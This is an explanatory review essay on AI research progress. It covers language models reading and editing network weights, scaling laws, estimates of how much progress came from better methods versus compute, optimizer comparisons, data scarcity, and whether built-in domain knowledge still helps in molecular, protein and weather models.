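*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) compared constructed and learned weights on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has 210 tasks, such as repairing, merging or compressing small networks. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times, but could not train or fit anything. It passed 83% of 1,461 attempts, including all 478 that used weights constructed by a program. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved learned weights.

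Some of the constructed networks were hard to analyze. In one task, Astra had to find the number of steps after which a network's outputs repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion, but a test run showed only 1,024 steps. Astra read the period of each internal counter from the weights and combined the periods with the Chinese remainder theorem. It passed all 20 attempts without running the network.

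Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds in a photo classifier by rewriting its last layer. It averaged the two breeds' weights, and all ten of its attempts failed. Suppose the first breed's weights are (4, 0), the second's are (0, 4), and a photo of the first breed has features (1, 0). The average, (2, 2), gives the photo a score of 2 instead of 4, so a rival class with a score of 3 wins. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4) and keeps the score at 4. This rule worked on eight of the ten networks, and Astra found it itself after the researchers told it that the features are never negative.

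The difficulty may come more from data Astra never saw than from training. Astra failed 6% of the time when the task depended on learned weights but not on unseen data, and 31% when success also depended on real images it never saw. A constructed network contains everything needed to check an answer, but a photo classifier's behavior also depends on what photographs are like.

The gap is also closing quickly. On 30 attempts at ten tasks, chosen because Astra had done worst on them, Astra passed 43% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 97%. Of the 15 attempts that depended on unseen photographs, Astra passed 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 14.

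### Repairing a language model

The most widely noticed result in the original post concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it hits its length limit. Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% and cut the share of answers that hit the limit from 93% to 33%. The same approach hardly helped a model that rarely loops, so the improvement came from less repetition rather than added mathematical skill.

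Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, argues that Astra's work on Qwen had little to do with reading raw weights. Astra wrote Python programs and ran Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems, as a human engineer would. Only three experiments in the post had Astra read raw numbers without any code, and their networks had at most 172,000 weights. Honnibal criticizes the post for presenting separate techniques as one ability.

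Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) later showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the edit is a form of activation steering, a known method that pushes a model's internal signals in a chosen direction. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same effect with a standard optimization method, changing an eighth as many weights and taking a few minutes instead of Astra's roughly eight hours. Astra still found a working repair largely by itself, which is useful even if the method isn't new.

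Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimize network weights directly, in place of optimizers such as Adam. Goedecke compares this to having a language model write machine code, which is possible but usually worse than writing source code and compiling it. He expects AI to help more by improving training.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a set of 42 tasks scored from 0 to 1, provides some support for Goedecke's view. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 at writing small networks and 0.74 at reading them, but 0.40 at repairs and 0.21 at compression. It scored 0.49 at telling impossible edits from difficult ones, about the same as guessing. These scores are lower bounds, because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as zero until someone reviews them. On repairs to language models, no tested system came close to a fix fitted by gradient descent.

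## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

Researchers could not cleanly test in computer chess whether a better method keeps its advantage as compute grows, because too many other things changed between engine versions. This is easier to test with language models, because researchers can train dozens of small ones, change one part at a time and fit a formula to how the error falls as the models get bigger. They still disagree about how much progress came from better methods, partly because the answer depends on how much compute a model uses.

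### Measuring a better method

The most widely cited scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, write it as:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. With the constants from the Chinchilla study, a model with one billion weights and 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Ten times as much compute, spread evenly over weights and data, reduces the loss to 2.32.

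When weights and data grow together, the part of the loss above E falls roughly as a power of compute. A better method can lower this curve, make it steeper, or both. Researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old method's result at compute C, the gain is f(C). A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute.

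Suppose that the old method's error falls as C^−0.05 and the new one's as C^−0.06. The two errors are equal when

(C/f)^−0.06 = C^−0.05, so C/f = C^(5/6) and f(C) = C^(1/6)

The gain is 1,000-fold at 10¹⁸ operations and 10,000-fold at 10²⁴. Someone who measured the gain with small models and again years later with large ones would report a tenfold improvement, even though nobody had invented anything in between. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at any amount of compute.

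### The early estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known image networks and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Better chips gave about an 11-fold improvement over the same period. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass.

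The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%. One likely reason is that older methods need enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard target, if they can reach it at all.

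The best-known estimate for language models is much larger. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) collected the results of hundreds of published models and fitted a scaling law with extra terms for the year. They concluded that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with efficiency doubling every eight months. In their formula, the quality of methods depends only on the date, and this implies the same gain for every developer and model size.

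### Rebuilding the 22,000 from its parts

If methods really improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to list and measure the improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights. An ablation swaps one component for an older or simpler version and measures how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

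Most of the gains were small. The two largest came from rescaling the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it (1.87-fold) and from using the AdamW optimizer instead of gradient descent with momentum (1.67-fold). A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. Changing the step-size schedule made less than a 5% difference.

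The gains from separate improvements also don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the transformer should need 21.7 times less compute, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four changes made to transformers since 2017, the prediction was 3.55 and the measurement 1.33. Their explanation is that components suit the systems around them, so an old component may perform worse in a modern system than in the one it was built for. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each new part contributed.

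Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and router-selected experts brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The loss above the floor E fell as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. By the same algebra as in the invented example, the transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. A transformer with the older components had almost the same slope as the modern one (0.089 against 0.093), so the newer components gave about the same gain at every size.

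They identified one other change whose value depends on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on a bigger model. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the data only 3.5 times larger. The Chinchilla study recommended increasing both by the same factor, so each would grow tenfold. The two rules give similar results for the model sizes that Kaplan's team had tested but diverge at larger sizes.

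Extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² operations, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each change's share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain. By this measure, two changes account for 88% of the total. In both, people decided how a network uses its compute. Hand-designed components of this kind also lasted longest in chess and vision.

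The 22,000 figure therefore doesn't apply to every developer. By these estimates, a developer with only 10¹⁶ operations of compute gained about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold gain from better chips. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2-fold.

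The total of 3,360 is fragile because it extends curves from very small models across at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The baseline is also uncertain, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly studied how to scale LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. The finding that the gap widens is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues observed it within the range they tested. The two scale-dependent changes also kept their majority share under every variation they tried.

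### Corrections and newer estimates

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem with the 22,000 figure. Developers decide how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods tend to use less data, their models do surprisingly well on small datasets. A fit that has no measure of the methods then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much progress to the passage of time, which it uses as a proxy for better methods.

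Some evidence suggests that this happened. The exponent for data, β, was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. The estimate could also be biased downward, because the developers with the most data may also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in one case and 16.5% in the other.

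Applying the ninefold correction to the rate over the whole period would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about 3-fold, because it divides the gain's logarithm by nine. The full correction is probably too large, since Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a 7.9-fold gain even on tiny models.

The fitted trends also count better training text as a better method. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Much of the improvement in text came from filtering, for instance with a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly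 multiple-choice. They suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have room to absorb worse text.

Newer estimates of the overall rate differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares recent models with older ones that scored about as well but used more training compute, and gets rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers the rate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its estimate of 3.5 uses only two model families to determine the effect of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gives most weight to the decline in compute needed to run, rather than train, a model with a fixed level of ability.

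In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection could be devastating for the 2024 estimate. But Ho's own best guess is much higher, about 10-fold a year, partly because it includes training after the main phase.

| Source | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Image networks matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | Published language models, 2012–2023 |
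| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Extrapolation from small experiments, 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6 | Small models, recipes and text together, 2019–2025 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | Length of tasks completed |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | About 10 (2 to 400) | Recent models matching older ones |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | Pool of four estimates |
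| Epoch AI | About 10 (2 to 50) | Ho's judgment, all training included |

The lowest recent figure comes from controlled experiments on small models, and the highest come from comparisons of large models that differ in many ways. This pattern could result from gains that grow with scale or from unrecorded improvements in data and later training.

These rates roughly show how progress divides between compute and methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. If the two multiply, methods contributed between 30% and 53% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. At Ho's rate of 10, the share would be 59%.

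But if the gain from a method depends on compute, the contributions of compute and methods don't simply multiply, and there may be no single correct way to split progress between them. In that case, some of the progress these calculations credit to methods would not have happened if training runs had stopped growing in 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence as weak evidence against projecting past rates into the future.

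### Do better optimizers survive fair tests?

Optimizers are useful for testing claims about hand-designed methods because researchers can replace the optimizer and leave everything else alone. Since about 2023, many papers have reported optimizers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that much of this advantage came from comparisons with poorly tuned AdamW. Several of the papers had run AdamW with settings borrowed from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

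Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten rivals equally carefully. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, from the Chinchilla study's recommended 20 tokens per weight to eight times that. To calculate a rival's speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the rival's loss.

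No rival to AdamW was more than about 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, transform each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup was largest for the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the speedup no longer improved scores on other benchmarks, where models trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and those trained with Muon 67.0%. A scaling law fitted to the results predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at seven billion weights with the standard amount of data.

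That prediction may not hold. The developers of Kimi K2, a far larger model, chose a version of Muon, and several of these optimizers had a larger advantage when trained on more data per weight. Rankings also depend on the set-up. A similar benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to that study's smaller batches. Rankings can also change late in training, when the loss curves can cross as the step size shrinks.

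The optimizers' advantage was biggest in small experiments and shrank as the models grew, while the transformer's advantage increased with model size. A researcher who tested both only on tiny models would have overrated the optimizers and underrated the transformer.

### When data runs out before compute

More compute helps only if there is still data to learn from. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%, while the compute used for the main phase of training grows fourfold. Developers may therefore have to train on the same text many times.

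The Chinchilla formula doesn't cover this case. In it, a larger N always reduces the loss, and D doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Bryant and Liu propose a replacement:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of examples seen, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. The overfitting part grows with N, so for a fixed amount of data there is a best model size, beyond which a bigger model does worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu tested the formula on training runs with more compute or data than the runs used to fit it, and it beat five alternatives in 16 of 18 comparisons.

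Kim and colleagues saw this kind of overfitting when they limited the training data to 200 million tokens. With the usual training method, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of passes through the data for each. They then strengthened weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models kept doing better throughout the range they tested.

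The two findings are compatible because Bryant and Liu fit new constants for each training method. The size at which a model becomes too large for its data depends on the training method. In this experiment, one hand-chosen setting determined whether extra compute helped or hurt.

Kim and colleagues also found that training an ensemble was a better use of compute than training one enormous model. An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starting weights, whose predictions are averaged. The usual method never got below a loss of 3.75. With stronger weight decay, extrapolating the results gives a limit of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size, but an ensemble of just three models with 300 million weights each already got below 3.43. The predicted limit for an ensemble, as both the number of models and their size grow without bound, is 3.17. The usual method would need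 about five times as much data to reach that loss.

No one can train the models in these limits, and each limit comes from curves fitted to a handful of sizes. But the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, with five models of 1.4 billion weights, improved results as much as having 3.75 times as much data would. They also had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on that text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage and took an eighth of the compute to run.

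The approach also worked for extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, scored an average of 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. Smaller batches and repeated passes over the data contributed to this result, as did combining the models. Compute replaced data in this case, but only after people had found training methods that made this possible.

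### What can compute replace?

More compute can easily replace a method whose gain is the same at every size. An optimizer that is 1.4 times as fast has the same effect as 40% more compute, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, developers get that increase in about two and a half months. This is a reason not to spend years on such an improvement, though it can still save a lot of money on a large training run.

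Using more compute to make up for not having the transformer would be much harder. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match a well-proportioned transformer in 2023. At the same growth rate, compute would take between four and five years to increase that much, and the gap would have widened further by then.

Some methods can't be replaced by more compute, because the extra compute is useless without them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long inputs. The original transformer could in theory read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit its memory demands left the processors almost idle. A 2019 change to the attention mechanism made long inputs practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later versions recovered most of the loss. Patel and Han think that the main contribution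 of model research in general was to make extra compute usable. As networks and computer clusters grew, gradients exploded, memory ran out and training became very slow, and researchers removed these obstacles one by one. Most of that work appears to have no benefit when tested in a small experiment.

The benefit of better methods also depends on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a system's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles the capability from 50 to 100, but raising it again to 20 adds nothing unless T also increases. The real relationship is surely less rigid, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the gains from some of the largest improvements in methods depended partly on compute.

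This makes good methods expensive to find as well as to use. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some ideas make small models worse but would improve large ones. Researchers who can afford only small experiments would discard those ideas.

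## When does built-in human knowledge still help?

As compute grows, a better method can become more valuable, as the transformer did, or less valuable, as the new optimizers did. The same could be true of methods that contain knowledge of a particular problem, such as the geometry of molecules or the laws of physics. Sutton's essay implies that these methods become less valuable, but two researchers disputed this soon after the essay appeared in 2019.

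The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in "A Better Lesson" that convolutional networks succeed partly because people built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would take orders of magnitude more computation for no benefit. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher known for work on symmetric networks, argued in "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" that a network needs little built-in knowledge when it has plenty of examples, but that human knowledge has to fill the gaps when examples are few.

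### A head start or a steeper curve?

On many tasks, error falls with compute C roughly as F/C^γ. If built-in knowledge only lowers F, a method without it can reach the same error by using a fixed multiple of the compute. If the knowledge raises γ, that multiple grows with compute, as it did for the transformer. If it lowers γ, the method with built-in knowledge eventually does worse than the one without it, as Sutton expects.

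Rotation symmetry is a good test case because it is exactly true and designers can leave it out. Suppose the force on an atom is (3, 0), an arrow pointing right. If someone gives the whole molecule a quarter turn counterclockwise, the force becomes (0, 3), because physics has no preferred direction. A network is equivariant if its outputs always turn with its inputs:

f(Rx) = R f(x)

Here x stands for the positions of the atoms and R for any rotation. A designer can guarantee that the network follows the rule by having it add up arrows between atoms, each multiplied by a number that depends only on distances. Turning the molecule turns the arrows but doesn't change the distances. A plain network receives the coordinates as ordinary numbers and has to learn the rule from examples. Researchers often help it by adding rotated copies of the training examples, a form of data augmentation.

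### Molecules and colliding objects

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained a plain transformer and one with built-in symmetry to predict how solid objects move and collide, with compute budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The symmetric transformer's error was about half as large at every budget, but it did not fall measurably faster as compute increased. The exponents relating error to compute were 0.268 for the plain transformer and 0.236 for the symmetric one, a difference within the margin of error. At its measured rate of improvement, the plain transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to match the symmetric one's error.

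That lead may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted operations rather than training time. Two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time, and the symmetric transformer used the hardware less efficiently. Its lead over the plain transformer was much larger with little data, but data augmentation closed the gap when the plain transformer was trained for thousands of passes through the data.

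Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached the opposite conclusion for molecules. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict energies and forces:

| Network | Built-in geometry | Exponent γ | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No rotation symmetry | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Symmetric, using arrows | 0.17 | 33% |
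| GemNet-OC | Symmetric, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Symmetric, using more detailed directional patterns | 0.40 | 60% |

With these exponents, eSEN's compute-equivalent gain over the plain network more than quadruples with every tenfold increase in compute. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh augmented the plain network's training data with five rotated copies of each example, its exponent stayed the same and training took six times as much compute.

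However, the four networks differ in more than symmetry. EGNN is fully symmetric, yet its exponent is barely higher than the plain network's. The networks with much higher exponents also describe the arrangement of groups of atoms in more detail. Within eSEN, adding more detailed directional patterns steepened the curve, even though every version was symmetric. The results are therefore better evidence for detailed geometry than for symmetry alone. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) raises a related problem with earlier comparisons, which do not separate symmetry's effect on the slope from the difficulty of the task.

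In a larger experiment, geometric knowledge also became less useful as the training data grew. Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, trained a network that predicts molecular energies and forces with and without hints about angles and distances. In a network with 85 million weights, leaving out the hints raised the force error by 10% with 4 million training examples (from 6.88 to 7.55) but by only 3% with 102 million (from 5.10 to 5.23). Without the hints, the energy error on the larger dataset was slightly lower, and the network ran more than three times as fast.

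This change seems to require a network large enough to learn the geometry for itself, as well as more data. In a network with 35 million weights, leaving out the hints raised the force error by 9% on both datasets. By contrast, a component that lets every atom draw information from every other became more valuable. Removing it from the larger network raised the force error by 12% on the small dataset and 18% on the large one. Like the transformer, this component affects how a network uses its computation and contains little chemistry.

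The experiment doesn't directly contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh. None of Qu and colleagues' networks had rotation symmetry built in, and all of them kept one other physical assumption by using a component that combines information only from each atom's near neighbors.

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed much more of the built-in knowledge. They trained an almost unmodified language-model transformer with a billion weights on 4 million molecules and compared it with an eSEN that had six million weights and used similar training compute. The transformer had a lower energy error (118 against 130 thousandths of an electronvolt) but a force error about 40% higher. It learned rotation symmetry almost perfectly, but Kreiman and colleagues trained it on rotated copies, so they supplied the symmetry through the data. Its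 early layers paid little attention to atoms beyond 6 to 12 ångströms, which is about where designers of other networks set a cutoff by hand.

A plain network, with no symmetry built in, can learn a symmetry only over the range its training examples cover. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes networks trained on a 50° range of directions and tested around the full circle. Within that range, the largest plain network had lower error than a network with the symmetry built in, which had 56 times fewer weights. Outside it, the plain network's error was 10 to 155 times as high. Making the network bigger didn't fix this, but training it on rotated copies of the examples that covered the whole circle did.

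Natural data sometimes already contains rotated copies of the same patterns. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on turbulent flow came closer to rotation symmetry as the number of examples grew, even without augmentation. But many scientific fields have little data. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) reports that built-in symmetry helps most with small networks and small datasets, which are the usual conditions in the kind of fluid modeling it studied. This supports Welling's argument.

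An earlier version of the test used images. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that vision transformers did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but caught up or overtook them with 14 million to 300 million. Three years later, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, and the networks performed as well as vision transformers trained with similar compute. The assumption that Brooks defended clearly helped with little data and seems to have neither helped nor hurt with a lot.

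### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind system that made it possible to predict these shapes accurately, contained a lot of biological and geometric knowledge. It started by finding related proteins and aligning their sequences, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch in the folded shape. It also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and updated the entries in triangles, because the distances between amino acids have to be consistent. If A is 5 units from B and B is 4 units from C, A can't be more than 9 units from C. Its final stage had rotation symmetry built in.

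Designers have since removed these parts one after another. AlphaFold 3 replaced built-in rotation symmetry with data augmentation because, according to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from the symmetry. It kept the pair table and the triangle updates. Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) dropped those as well and consists of standard transformer blocks. Instead of alignments, it uses the output of a language model trained on protein sequences.

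ESMFold, an older system, makes a useful comparison because it also replaces alignments with a protein language model but keeps the pair table and triangle updates. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| System | Alignments | Triangle updates | Easier test (CAMEO22) | Harder test (CASP14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
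| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold is far behind AlphaFold 2 on the harder test, but ESMFold is even further behind despite using triangle updates, so those updates probably don't explain most of the gap. AlphaFold 2's alignments are a more likely cause, because they contain information about evolution that a language model seems to capture only partly. The comparison is rough, because the three systems also differ in size, training data and objective.

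SimpleFold still relied indirectly on AlphaFold's geometry. Laboratories had determined only about 160,000 of its training structures. For the largest model, Wang and colleagues added about 8.6 million predicted structures from public AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold collections. The network learned from the outputs of systems that had the geometry built in, much as Stockfish's network learned from Leela. It is unknown whether a plain transformer could have reached these scores from laboratory data alone, and there may be too little of that data to find out.

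### Weather

Weather forecasting is a test of whether a much larger body of built-in knowledge helps. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into cells and use equations of motion to calculate how each cell changes. Learned models train on about 40 years of past weather without those equations. Hybrid models combine the two approaches. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google introduced in 2024, uses equations to calculate how air moves and a neural network to handle processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation.

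By 2026, learned weather models were often better on average than physics-based ones, but it was unclear how well they handled record-breaking weather. A network has no training examples beyond the record, while the physical equations still apply there. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with the main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is physics-based. The learned models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and the errors grew with the size of the record. They concluded that such models are structurally limited in unprecedented conditions.

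Two studies from October 2026 dispute that conclusion because the comparison used single forecasts. Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow will be either 36°C or 42°C, with equal probability. A network trained to minimize squared error should predict the average, 39°C, so it will never forecast a record even if it has learned the odds perfectly. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible future, so it forecasts a record half the time. The difference comes from the training objective, not from how well the network has learned about extreme heat.

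A fairer test uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. The table shows the results for Google's WeatherNext 2, the better of two learned models, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, with and without a standard statistical correction to the ECMWF forecasts.

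| Measure | Physics ensemble | Physics, corrected | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in overall score, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 25% |
| Improvement at predicting whether heat records will fall, three days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast (ideally 1) | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

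WeatherNext 2 did best on three of the four measures. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 did, but partly because it forecast too many.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on forecasts two to ten days ahead. The learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range, and their advantage on heat grew as the records became more extreme. Their advantage on wind shrank with more extreme records and longer ranges. When the team re-examined single forecasts for 2020, using a different reconstruction of the actual weather as the reference could reverse the rankings. Even the single forecasts of learned models may contain more information than Zhang and colleagues' results suggest. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*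 (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model and found that two of the three learned models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

Physics equations no longer give the best forecasts of heat a few days ahead, even when the heat exceeds the historical record. But learned models still depend on them indirectly. The main training dataset, ERA5, combines observations with a physics model to fill in the weather where nobody measured it. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physics model helped produce.

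In 2024, the hybrid model NeuralGCM was competitive with the best learned models for forecasts up to ten days ahead and with ECMWF's ensemble up to 15 days ahead. It could also simulate several decades of climate, although it was not reliable for climates very different from today's. Neither October study included a hybrid, so they don't show how NeuralGCM compares on records.

### Do language models run on human knowledge?

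Training on rotated molecules, predicted proteins or reconstructed weather puts human knowledge into the data instead of the network. Training language models on human text does this on the largest scale. Anna Rogers calls this a loophole in her essay for the machine-learning conference ICLR, *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026). Sutton warned researchers against building in what they know about a problem, but his warning doesn't cover what other people know and write down. Good text, unlike games of chess or Go, has to come from people, so Rogers argues that scaling up language models has made the field more dependent on human knowledge.

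Sutton has similar doubts. In a 2025 interview that Rogers quotes, he said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He asked whether these models will run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience.

Rogers compares current practice with early AI, in which researchers wrote hundreds of language patterns by hand. Developers now choose training data by testing which selection does best on particular benchmarks, and she sees this as replacing each pattern with hundreds of examples of it. She also cites OpenAI's exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as a sign that task-specific knowledge is still the best strategy. This example is weaker because, as she notes, Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

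Companies now make some of this material to order. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that developers spend billions of dollars paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of early AI, where specialists helped turn their reasoning into rules. Patel thinks that a system able to learn on the job wouldn't need such training. He accepts that teaching a common skill once may be more efficient than having every copy learn it, but doubts that this applies to the many skills specific to one company.

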